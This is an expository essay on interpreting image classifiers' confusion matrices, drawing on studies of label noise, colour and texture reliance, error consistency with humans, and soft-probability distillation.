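In one test without planted errors, Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network to predict whether photographs of celebrities had the label "attractive". It was wrong about 20% of the time, but among people with a given attribute, such as heavy makeup, it applied the label about as often as the label appeared in the data. They had given the network no information about these attributes.

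They also examined how AlexNet classified dogs. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet, and AlexNet classified 20.9% of all dogs as terriers, although it was often wrong about which ones. This is a weaker test than it might seem, because AlexNet misjudged whether a dog was a terrier in only 8.7% of cases, so its share of terriers had to fall between 13.7% and 31.1%.

The effect disappears in two cases that help to explain it. A simple fully connected network did not reproduce the result with cats. It gets about 37% of CIFAR-10 images wrong even when trained on the correct labels, so it can't reliably tell cats from dogs. A WideResNet that stopped training early also failed to reproduce the result, because it had not yet fitted the wrong labels and so had no such errors to carry over to the test images.

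The effect also fails when many classifiers vote on each image. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 classifiers on handwritten digits after giving 40% of the zeros the label 1. For most test images, the classifiers' answers split in nearly the same proportions as the training labels for that digit. Whether a classifier misclassified a particular zero therefore depended mainly on which training images had wrong labels. If each of 100 networks independently had a 30% chance of classifying a given cat as an object, a majority would almost never do so.

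The conjecture remains partly informal. It applies to "natural" data, and Nakkiran and Bansal acknowledge that they can't yet specify which data and classifiers qualify.

### Does the network have a concept of a cat?

Nakkiran and Bansal prove that the conjecture also holds, under a mild condition, for a nearest-neighbour classifier. This method learns no concepts. It stores the training images and gives each new image the label of the closest stored image, by a fixed measure of distance. The localised errors are therefore not enough to show that the network formed a concept of a cat by itself.

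The cat example shows how the short proof works. Suppose that the method can separate cats from everything else with an error of at most *ε*. The stored image closest to a new cat is then nearly always another cat. The mild condition is that the closest stored images differ from a random sample of all images by at most *δ*. About 30% of the cats among them therefore have the label "object", and the method passes this label on to about 30% of the new cats. Its answers match the noisy labels to within *ε + δ*.

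Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests, also reproduced planted errors in tasks with DNA sequences, wines and mushrooms. The localised errors therefore show that a method can separate cats from other animals, but not that it represents cats as a category in any richer sense.

The same test would probably work for divisions that nobody would call concepts. Nakkiran and Bansal cite a finding by Gilboa and Gur-Ari that CIFAR-10 networks tend to cluster left-facing and right-facing horses separately. If we mislabelled 30% of the left-facing horses, the resulting errors would probably be confined to left-facing horses.

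The wrong labels may also have created the distinction that the experiment detected. During training, 30% of cats and no other animals had the label "object", so telling cats from other animals helped the network predict the labels. It would not have helped if the labels had been correct.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, avoid this problem. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels. By the end of training, images with the same label had almost identical last-layer representations, but the small remaining differences still reflected the original classes, and a clustering algorithm could recover all ten. Since the labels didn't distinguish between the two classes in a pair, this is better evidence that networks separate categories without being told to. However, finding it required examining the representations,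 not just the network's answers.

### Photographs without colour

Changing the test images instead of the training labels leaves the network as it was, so the test can't create the distinctions it detects. Alsallakh's team did this in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* by converting the ImageNet validation photographs to greyscale and running GoogLeNet on them again. They measured the change in group-level precision, which is the share of images assigned to a group that really belong to it:

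| Group | Change in precision |
|---|---|
| dishes | −67% |
| fruits | −60% |
| vegetables | −43% |
| wheeled vehicles | −3% |
| structures | −3% |
| measuring instruments | −1% |
| electronic equipment | 0% |
| seats | 0% |

The small changes for artefacts are as informative as the large ones for food. If greyscale photographs were simply too unfamiliar for the network, its performance should have dropped for seats and vehicles too.

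Recognition of some artefacts did depend on colour. The drop was 84% for lifeboats, 58% for tennis balls, 48% for jack-o'-lanterns and 42% for lipsticks. In the training photographs, objects in each of these classes had a particular colour, while most other artefacts varied widely in colour. The network relied on a consistent colour even when the objects also had a distinctive shape.

The team traced this reliance to particular neurons. In one of GoogLeNet's intermediate layers, the neuron most relevant to strawberries detected red objects. The next three detected dots, bumps and triangular natural objects. Photographs of greyscale or unripe strawberries did not activate the red-detecting neuron, so the network often misclassified them.

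GoogLeNet confused the greyscale food mainly with tableware, cookware, containers, coverings, fungi and fishes. Several of these groups are artefacts, whereas more than 98% of the errors on colour photographs stayed within the natural or the artefact block. Colour therefore seems to have helped the network distinguish food from artefacts. Without it, a plate or bowl in the photograph may have had more influence on the answer.

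Precision is an awkward measure of this effect because it combines two kinds of error. Suppose that a network labels 90 fruits and 10 other things "fruit", which gives a precision of 90%. If it then misses two thirds of those fruits but still mislabels the 10 other things, its precision falls only to 75%. A drop as large as 60% suggests that the network missed nearly all the fruits, or that it also began to call many other things fruit. Separately reporting the share of fruits recognised would show which happened.

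The team found a similar pattern when they rotated the photographs by 90 degrees. Performance fell by 55% for vehicles and 50% for buildings, which mostly appear in one orientation, but by only 4% for invertebrates, which the training photographs show at many angles.

### Maple and oak leaves

Greyscale removes colour from every class at once. Fröhlich and colleagues instead changed it in a single pair of classes that their ResNet-50 often confused, maple trees and oak trees. They had noticed that the maples in CIFAR-100 often have red or yellow autumn leaves, while most of the oaks are green. To test whether the network relied on this difference, they recoloured the trees in ten photographs by hand:

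| Photographs | New colour | Effect on the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 autumn-coloured maples | green | Two changed from maple to oak, and one became willow |
| 2 green maples | autumn colours | One changed from oak to maple, and one stayed maple, with its probability rising from 14.62% to 15.67% |
| 5 oaks | autumn colours | Two changed from oak to maple, and three stayed oak with a higher probability for maple |

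The answer changed for six of the ten photographs, and all ten shifted in the expected direction. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go in the expected direction only about once in a thousand tries. But ten hand-picked photographs can't show how large the effect is across the dataset, and one of the shifts was only about one percentage point. Editing the photographs might also have changed more than the leaf colour. Recolouring the sky instead would be a useful control.

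Frequent errors between maples and oaks suggest that the network represents them as similar. The test shows that colour is not the source of this similarity, because the network uses colour to tell the trees apart and makes mistakes when a maple is green or an oak has autumn leaves. The similarity must come from other features that the trees share, which this experiment did not test.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

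Another way to provoke errors is to combine features of two classes in one image and see which class the network predicts. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the family that includes AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.) They made these "cue-conflict" images using style transfer, which redraws one image with the textures of another.

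One of these images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave it a probability of 63.9% for "Indian elephant", 26.4% for "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% for "black swan", leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. The elephant's texture is the obvious explanation for this error, whereas a network that confused cats with elephants in ordinary photographs might do so for many reasons.

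On these images, networks trained on ImageNet strongly favoured texture, while people favoured shape. Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on a stylised version of ImageNet, and it learned to rely on shape. The preference for texture therefore depended on the training images and was not fixed by the architecture.

The claim that image networks are biased towards texture became very influential. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the experiment behind it:

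- The texture in a cue-conflict image often brings colour and pieces of shape with it, such as parts of an object's outline, so a choice of the "texture" class may not be due to texture.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from the whole image therefore receives more evidence for the texture class.
- The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have led them to pay attention to shape.

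They also argue that preferring one cue to another differs from relying on it. Suppose a cat's shape adds 2 to the "cat" score, its texture adds 3, and all other classes score zero. If we remove the texture, "cat" still wins by 2 to 0. But if we replace the cat's texture with an elephant's, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2. This network follows texture whenever the two cues conflict, but loses no accuracy when texture is removed.

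Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 broad categories and tested 20 people along with the networks. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, with a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. This table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

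| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

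ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy when Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape than when they reduced texture. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training made the same architecture much less sensitive to the loss of local shape, and CLIP's results came closest to those of the human participants.

However, the comparison between shape and texture is not quite fair. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling with the 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical version of their smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy more. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce features without removing them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges that could affect the network in other ways.

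Comparing people and networks on the same altered photographs avoids the problem of unequal strength. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so this network depended on texture more than people did. It also depended more on local shape, with losses of 24% for people and 72% for the network. These results are compatible with the cue-conflict experiment, because a network can rely on local shape for many of its correct answers and still favour texture when the two disagree.

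The choice of photographs also matters, because most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These may contain several strong cues, so that losing one has little effect. The small average effect of greyscale is consistent with the large drops for food in Alsallakh's test, since the 16 categories, which include airplanes, knives and ovens, contain no food. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images, colour mattered more in most of the medical datasets, and texture mattered more in aerial and satellite images.

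To identify which features cause a confusion group, researchers would need to compare the wrong answers, not just the accuracy, before and after each change, as Alsallakh's team did with greyscale food. For example, if cats and dogs form a group mainly because of their fur, smoothing the fur should increase the share of misclassified cats that are labelled as something outside the group.

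## Does the pattern belong to the network, or to the images and labels?

ImageNet's validation set contains a photograph labelled "bee" that shows a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. If a network answers "fly", the confusion matrix records an error, even though the network is right. Enough photographs like this would make bees and flies look like a confusion group, regardless of how the network represents them.

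A network may confuse two classes because of the images and labels. A label may be wrong, the definitions of the two classes may overlap, a picture may contain a second object, or one class may have had more training images than the other. Researchers can check for each of these causes. They can also compare the network's mistakes with those of other networks and of people, because a mistake that every classifier makes is poor evidence about any one of them.

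### Wrong labels

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) measured how many of a network's apparent errors are real. Their network, a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters, was right on 89.5% of the validation images by the usual count, which accepts one label per image. For about 20,000 of these images, experts had earlier listed all the labels they considered acceptable. When any listed label counted as correct, the network made 676 mistakes on those images.

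Five reviewers then examined all 676 mistakes, using the other validation images in each class as a guide to what the class covers. In 298 cases (44%), they judged the network's answer correct or at least arguable, or the original label wrong. In one photograph, the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no other obvious sign of being a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that its taxis were the same model.

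The review left 378 errors, or 2.1% of the images, compared with 10.5% by the usual count. If these images are typical, about four fifths of the errors in this network's ordinary confusion matrix come from wrong labels or from allowing only one label per image. These labeling problems would account for a much smaller share of a less accurate network's errors. AlexNet is wrong on 42.6% of images by the usual count, so the same 8.4 percentage points would make up only about a fifth of its errors.

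Even a few wrong labels matter if they involve the same pair of classes. Suppose five of the 100 "cats" in the four-class example are really dogs. A network that recognises 85% of dogs would call about four of them dogs, and these correct answers would make up a quarter of the errors counted in that cell. Correcting the labels would lower the estimated similarity of cats and dogs from 0.168 to about 0.145.

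The training labels can be at fault too. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that have exact duplicates in the training set under a different label. Most either show classes that are hard to tell apart, such as two dog breeds, or could reasonably have several labels. These pairs of labels amount to a small confusion matrix for the labelling process, independent of any network.

A ResNet-50 gave the official validation label for only 26.9% of the duplicated images. When the researchers removed the duplicates from the training set and retrained the network, the figure rose to 40.2%, so the network had evidently learned some of the conflicting labels. Nakkiran and Bansal's planted errors show that networks can also apply such labels to new images.

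The 378 remaining errors support the idea that confusions reflect similarity. The reviewers judged that 64% were between similar classes. In another 14.3%, the object had no ImageNet class of its own but resembled one that did, such as a chinchilla that the network labeled a hamster. However, the reviewers judged similarity by eye, and most pairs of classes appeared only once or twice. The two most common pairs, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, appeared five times each.

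### Overlapping definitions

Sometimes both labels fit the image. Fröhlich and colleagues found that their transformer, trained on Tiny ImageNet, confused tabby cats with Egyptian cats but not with Persian cats. "Tabby" describes a coat pattern, not a breed, and many of the Egyptian cats in the dataset have that pattern. The transformer also often labeled convertibles as sports cars, and many of the dataset's sports cars are convertibles. ImageNet has separate classes for "missile" and "projectile missile", which Vasudevan and colleagues merged before their review.

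Researchers can test whether a confusion comes from the images and labels by asking people to sort the same photographs. If people who know the definitions can't separate two classes, the network's failure to do so doesn't need an explanation specific to the network.

Fröhlich and colleagues did this for five classes in CIFAR-100 that their ResNet-50 often confused: man, woman, boy, girl and baby. They asked 31 people, aged 21 to 66, to label photographs from these classes in five questionnaires of 100 questions each. They repeated some photographs to check whether people gave the same answer twice.

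People made fewer errors than the network, but they also confused boys, girls and babies with one another. A toddler could reasonably belong to any of the three classes, and in such small pictures the only clue to a child's sex may be the colour of a shirt. Some photographs show a man or woman holding a baby, so two labels are correct.

The researchers compared the two patterns by looking at graphs, so we don't know exactly how well they match. But the network makes more errors than people do, and ambiguous photographs can explain only about as many of its errors as people make. The rest need another explanation, such as a representation that captures too little of what distinguishes the classes.

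### A second object or a misleading setting

Fröhlich and colleagues' ResNet-50 probably mistook flatfish for men because many of the flatfish photographs show anglers holding up their catch. The photographs of men presumably contain few flatfish, which would explain why the network didn't also mistake men for flatfish.

Response bias also produces one-way confusions, but it affects many classes. A network that predicts "man" too readily should do so for seals and lamps as well as flatfish. If only the flatfish row has an excess of "man" predictions, we should look at the flatfish photographs.

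The flatfish sometimes ended up in the same group as the human classes. The similarity-choice formula would keep them apart if the network never called a man a flatfish, but it would also miss real similarities that appear in only one direction.

The network's confusion of flatfish with men faded between its second stage and its last. Plausibly, the second stage's activations reflected the angler, and later layers learned to give the fish more weight. If so, the early confusion arose because the network detected a person, not because it represented flatfish as similar to people.

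Pictures with several objects are common. Vasudevan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which roughly 20% of ImageNet images had more than one valid label. The setting can also lead a network to name an object that isn't there. Their transformer labeled a picture of a desk with a mouse and a monitor "desktop computer", although no computer was visible. It also labeled a hammer as a shovel. The hammer was standing upright outdoors, like the shovels in all ten of the most similar training images. No other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors.

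To confirm such an explanation, researchers could sort the photographs by whether they contain the suspected cue. If anglers cause the confusion, the network should rarely call a flatfish "man" when nobody is holding it. Researchers could also crop the angler out, much as Fröhlich and colleagues recoloured maple and oak leaves to test the effect of colour.

### Unequal class frequency

A network trained on many more dogs than cats can reduce its training errors by labelling ambiguous images "dog". In the earlier example, the two classes are normally distributed, with means 4 apart and a spread of 1. If the training set has ten times as many dogs as cats, the boundary that gives the fewest errors moves towards the cats by *ln(10) / 4*, or 0.58. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the network misclassifies 7.7% of cats and 0.5% of dogs, compared with 2.3% of each when the training set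 is balanced.

The representations are the same in both cases, and the similarity formula largely corrects for the difference. Another check is to retrain the network with equal numbers of images in each class and see whether the extra "dog" answers disappear. Both CIFAR collections are already balanced this way, so class frequency can't explain the confusions in networks trained on them.

But a network can favour one answer even when the categories have equal numbers of images. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, people and three networks classified photographs with increasing amounts of random noise into 16 categories. People continued to use all the categories, but at a noise level where they still recognised nearly half of the objects, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the images and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63%.

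These favourites differed between networks and between types of distortion, and did not simply follow the number of training images in each category. It is therefore safer to estimate response bias from a network's answers than from class sizes. The researchers suggest that the networks may treat noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object.

### Other classifiers as a control

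Suppose a network classifies 16% of cats as dogs. If ten other networks do the same on the same photographs, and people often do too, this is mainly evidence that the cats and dogs in these photographs are hard to tell apart. The network may well represent the two classes as similar, but we have learned little that is specific to it. If it also classifies 10% of cars as trucks while the others do so for only 2%, that difference is much better evidence about this network.

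The comparison works like the null models used to test confusion groups, except that other classifiers supply the expected errors. Other networks are an imperfect control because they often learn from the same training labels, so they can pick up the same mistakes. The classifiers that Deng and colleagues built from patch counts are a useful control for similarities that don't depend on a learned representation.

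Fröhlich and colleagues listed the five CIFAR-100 classes that their ResNet-50 misclassified most often and the five it misclassified least often, then did the same for their transformer. Otters and girls were on both lists of the hardest classes, and motorcycles, sunflowers and roads were on both lists of the easiest. Two lists of five classes chosen at random from the 100 would share only 0.25 classes on average. Some classes therefore seem to be hard or easy for both types of network.

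### Measuring shared failures

Error consistency measures how far two classifiers fail on the same inputs beyond what their accuracies predict. As Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, describe it, one records only whether each answer was right or wrong and then calculates Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

*κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)*

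Here *p_obs* is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and *p_exp* is the share expected if they failed independently. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 means their failures overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

Suppose two classifiers are each 80% accurate on 100 images, with these results:

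| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 |

If they failed independently, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. They actually agree on 80%, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. They are both wrong on ten images, compared with the four expected by chance.

Klein and colleagues show that when A and B are equally accurate, they agree as often as they would if B copied A's result, right or wrong, on a share of the images equal to kappa and succeeded or failed independently on the rest. Here that share is 37.5%.

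Kappa can't reach 1 when two classifiers differ in accuracy, because the more accurate one must be right on some images that the other gets wrong. For example, if a network is 95% accurate and a person is 75% accurate, they disagree on at least 20% of the images, so kappa is at most 0.27. If exactly one of the two is perfect, kappa is zero. A low kappa can therefore come from a difference in accuracy, and not only from a difference in which images are hard for each classifier.

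### Images that every network passes or fails

Networks usually have high error consistency with one another. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, each with one change, such as a different architecture, optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), image order or set of random starting weights. Kappa between the variants and the original network was around 0.7 in every case. Changing the architecture made little more difference than allowing small random variations in the hardware's calculations.

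The researchers trace this agreement to the images. In one comparison, 13 networks were all right on the same 48.2% of the validation images and all wrong on another 14.3%. Their average accuracy was 69%. If their errors had been independent and all images equally hard, all 13 would have been right on only about 0.8% of the images and wrong on almost none.

The pattern also held for 11 networks chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, CLIP, a network trained on stylised images and one that uses only small image patches. Meding and colleagues call 46.0% of the images "trivial" because at least ten of the 11 networks classified them correctly, and 11.5% "impossible" because at least ten got them wrong.

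Images that every network gets right, or every network gets wrong, can create substantial agreement by themselves. Suppose that all the networks are right on the same 46% of the images and wrong on the same 11.5%, and that on the rest each network independently has an even chance of being right. Any two of these networks would have a kappa of 0.52, although they agree only by chance on the images that could distinguish them.

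When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images from the test set, kappa fell sharply, in many cases to near zero. They conclude that the networks differ more than the full set suggests. They also argue that removing the images doesn't force this result, since two networks could still agree on the rest. But part of the fall does come from the removal itself. If there were only two networks, discarding every image on which they agree would leave only disagreements. With 11 or 13 networks, the effect is weaker but still lowers kappa.

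People can often tell which images will be hard for networks. Meding and colleagues showed participants pairs of images, one trivial for networks and one impossible, and participants correctly picked the trivial one 81.4% of the time. Individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%, and even people with no experience of machine learning did well. So the difficulty seems to come largely from something visible in the images.

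Meding and colleagues also report that wrong labels account for only a small part of the impossible images. But they identified wrong labels with software, which may not count an image with two valid labels as an error. Vasudevan and colleagues' ResNet-50 gave an acceptable answer for 80.1% of the duplicated images that experts had checked, and it gave the official answer far less often. For many "impossible" images, too, networks may give a reasonable answer that the official label doesn't allow.

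### The same images or the same wrong answers

Error consistency does not account for which wrong class a classifier assigns. If two networks fail on exactly the same 16 cats, but one labels them all dogs and the other labels them all trucks, their kappa is 1, although their confusions suggest very different category structures. Two networks could also each label 16 of 100 cats as dogs, but different sets of 16. Their confusion matrices would match even if their kappa were zero or below. Comparing confusion matrices is therefore more relevant to the networks' categories than comparing which images they misclassify.

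Two classifiers can also give the same wrong answer to the same image. Vasudevan and colleagues compared their transformer with a slightly more accurate network called Greedy Soups. The transformer had 378 errors and Greedy Soups had 341, though reviewers later overturned some of the errors attributed to Greedy Soups. About 170 images were on both lists, compared with the six or seven expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.46. The two networks gave the same wrong answer on all but 28 of those shared images.

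These shared answers had already been through the review, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain them. The two networks' confusions must come from something else they have in common, which might be the contents of the photographs, the training labels or similar representations. We can't determine which from the networks' agreement alone.

Goel and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of comparison to language models. According to Klein and colleagues, Goel's measure calculates kappa from the models' answers instead of from whether those answers are right, and adjusts the expected agreement for accuracy. Two models that choose the same wrong option therefore count as more alike than two that choose different wrong options.

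### Comparing whole matrices with people

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* reports that VGG-16's confusion matrix is similar to people's, but the similarity is less striking given how the researchers tested it. Three people provided 120 answers for each category of colour photographs. For each cell of the matrix, the researchers tested whether the number of human answers was compatible with the network's rate. Because they tested 272 cells, they used a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms.

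If VGG-16 made a particular error on 2% of the images in a category, people would have to make that error at least 10 times in 120, more than four times as often, for the test to detect a difference. People and the network could therefore differ considerably in how often they make rare confusions, even though the test found no significant difference in most cells.

In the same study, people and networks were given images with different amounts of noise so that their accuracies matched, at about 80%, 46% and 17%. Their confusion matrices were similar at the highest accuracy but diverged at the lower two, as the networks increasingly chose only a few categories. The accuracies were nearly equal, so a difference in the number of errors can't explain this. People and networks that make similar mistakes on clear photographs may therefore make different ones on harder images.

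In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, sixty students classified CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, with six answers for each image. Their average accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 97.0% for the best of five networks. Cats were the hardest category for people and for every network, and the confusion matrices of the three best networks were close to the human one.

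People and networks made mistakes on only some of the same images. All six people were right on 7,929 images, but the best network got about 108 of these wrong, which is over a third of its errors. Still, its error rate was only 1.4% on these images, compared with about 9.5% on images that at least one person got wrong, so it tended to fail on the same images as people. The study emphasises that networks also did better than people on the hardest images, but this is partly because those images were chosen based on people's mistakes.

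The same study summarises an experiment that Rajalingham and colleagues published in 2018, in which people, monkeys and networks identified objects in 2,400 images. There were 24 kinds of object, and each trial offered a choice between two. The networks' performance predicted which objects people would find hard to recognise, but not which individual images. Networks seem to match people more easily on classes than on single images, perhaps because averaging over many images hides the differences.

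### How different are people and networks?

Modern networks can be as accurate as people on distorted images and still get different images wrong. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, that were unlikely to have appeared in the networks' training data. One covered a photograph with small pieces of other pictures, and another rebuilt it as a mosaic. In a laboratory, 19 people gave 11,400 answers, choosing among 16 categories. The best network was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person.

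Li and colleagues give a range for error consistency between people and networks of 0.15 to 0.45 with their chart and 0 to 0.4 in their main text. Both ranges are far below 1. The researchers conclude that the networks solve the task differently from people, probably by using clues such as the parts of the background visible between the stickers.

The difference in accuracy does not explain these low values, since kappa could be as high as 0.60 with accuracies of 67.5% and 47.0%. Some of the agreement that Li and colleagues found must also come from the varying strength of the distortions, because both people and networks tend to succeed on mildly distorted images and fail on severely distorted ones. But only one person saw each image, so we can't tell from the data how well two people would agree, which is the natural standard of comparison.

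Klein and colleagues examined earlier data covering 52 networks and 17 types of distortion, in which several people had seen the same images. People were more consistent with one another than networks were with people, and this difference remained after they resampled the data to allow for random variation. They think the gap is probably real, but point out that people's accuracies are closer to one another's than to the networks', which alone should make the measured consistency between people somewhat higher.

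Differences between networks are much less certain. When Klein and colleagues ranked the 52 networks by their consistency with people, each network's 95% confidence interval overlapped its neighbours' intervals. They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. In its ranking for error consistency, a version of CLIP came first, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second.

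Kappa has a large uncertainty because it depends heavily on a small number of images. In the example with two classifiers at 80% accuracy, a kappa of 0.375 from 100 images has a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.60. With 1,000 images, the interval narrows to about 0.30 to 0.45, but a difference of 0.05 between two networks would still be hard to establish.

Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images per classifier, with an accuracy of around 75% and no higher than 90%. Very accurate classifiers make few errors to compare, and if one of them makes none in a small sample, kappa drops to zero. This is a practical reason to test people and networks on distorted images, although a network may confuse different categories on those images than on ordinary photographs.

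## What can be read when a classifier makes few errors?

A confusion matrix becomes harder to read as a classifier improves, because fewer errors are spread over the same number of cells. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. A network that classifies 90% of them correctly makes 5,000 errors, which fill at most 0.5% of the 999,000 error cells. If a network mislabels one in a thousand cat photographs as a truck, we need about 10,000 cat photographs to see that error ten times.

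When a classifier makes few errors, the examples it gets wrong are less typical of their class. If two classes are far apart compared with the spread within each, the network misclassifies only the most unusual members of each class, and what those resemble may reveal little about the other members. Wrong labels also account for a larger share of the errors as accuracy rises.

When a classifier makes few errors, researchers can look at the probabilities it assigns to the classes it did not choose, or give it harder images so that it makes more errors.

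### Probabilities of the wrong answers

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good network will hardly ever mistake the car for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The soft probabilities the network assigns to wrong classes allow such comparisons for every image, including those it classifies correctly.

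"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" also describes a network that gives one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. A confusion matrix counts both images in the same diagonal cell, but the probabilities show that the first 2 looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7.

The ratio of two soft probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so it carries the same information however small both probabilities are. The usual training penalty depends only on the probability of the true class, so it does not reward the network for getting this ratio right. Hinton and colleagues describe the ratios as a side effect of learning. For example, features that 2s share with 3s raise the score for 3 even when the answer is clearly 2.

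Averaging soft probabilities over a class can lose most of this information. If a network gives 99 cats a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a dog and one ambiguous cat a probability of 0.3, the average is 0.003, nearly all of it from the ambiguous cat. A table of such averages therefore describes typical cats little better than a confusion matrix does.

### Raising the temperature

Hinton and colleagues make small probabilities visible by dividing every score by a number *T*, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

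*p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)*

An ordinary softmax has a temperature of 1. For the first handwritten 2, scores of 0, −13.8 and −20.7 for the classes 2, 3 and 7 give the probabilities in the example. Raising the temperature changes them as follows:

| Temperature | 2 | 3 | 7 | Ratio of 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 0.058 | 0.015 | 4.0 |
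| 20 | 0.539 | 0.270 | 0.191 | 1.4 |

The order of the classes stays the same, but the wrong ones now have probabilities large enough to affect an average. In the example of the 100 cats, with only the classes cat and dog, the ambiguous cat contributes about 7% of the average probability of "dog" at a temperature of 5.

A higher temperature adds no information. As *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) explains, we get the same result by raising each ordinary probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to one. So researchers can change the temperature of a network even if they can't access its scores, provided they have its probabilities to enough precision.

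The best temperature depends on the purpose. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 was overconfident, and that a temperature of 1.9 brought its confidence close to its accuracy. Hinton and colleagues used a temperature of 20 to expose similarities between digits, but at that temperature the probabilities no longer estimate how often the network is right.

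High temperatures also give more weight to very low scores, which may be mostly noise because training hardly constrains them. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) adds that the size of the scores varies a lot between images. A single temperature can therefore leave almost no information about the wrong classes for some images and make the probabilities nearly uniform for others. An analyst should at least check that the groups stay the same when the temperature changes moderately.

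Confusions and soft probabilities agree only roughly. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compared one network's confusion rates with another's average soft probabilities, leaving out the correct class. The two sets of values shared a strong overall trend, but their average Jaccard similarity, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, was about 0.38. Some of the mismatch may come from comparing two different networks.

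Soft probabilities can also reveal groups without any labelled test images. Hinton and colleagues studied a network trained on JFT, a Google collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels. They clustered classes that tended to receive high probabilities for the same images. One cluster contained several car models, another contained bridges, viaducts and chimneys, and a third contained tea parties, Easter, bridal showers and baby showers. Several clustering algorithms gave similar results. But soft probabilities don't remove the problem of overlapping definitions, since "bridge" and "suspension bridge" can both be correct for the same photograph.

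### A student that never saw a 3

To test how much information the soft probabilities contain, Hinton and colleagues used distillation, which trains a small "student" network to match the soft probabilities of a larger "teacher". Their teacher, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network trained only on the correct labels made 146 errors. When it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

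They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3, so it recognised about 87% of the 3s even though it had trained on none. Most of the errors came from response bias. No training image had 3 as its correct answer, so the student had learned too low a constant for that class. When the researchers raised the constant by 3.5, the student missed only 14 of the 3s and recognised 98.6% of them.

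The value 3.5 was chosen using the test images, which makes the corrected result look slightly better than it should, but the 87% was measured without that correction. The student could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. For example, a 2 with a rounded lower half might get a higher probability of being a 3 than a 2 with a flat base. Training on such differences teaches the student which shapes count towards a 3.

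In a harder version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of the test images, but only 13.2% after the researchers lowered the constants for 7 and 8. Information about how just these two digits resemble the other eight was therefore enough for the student to recognise most of the test images.

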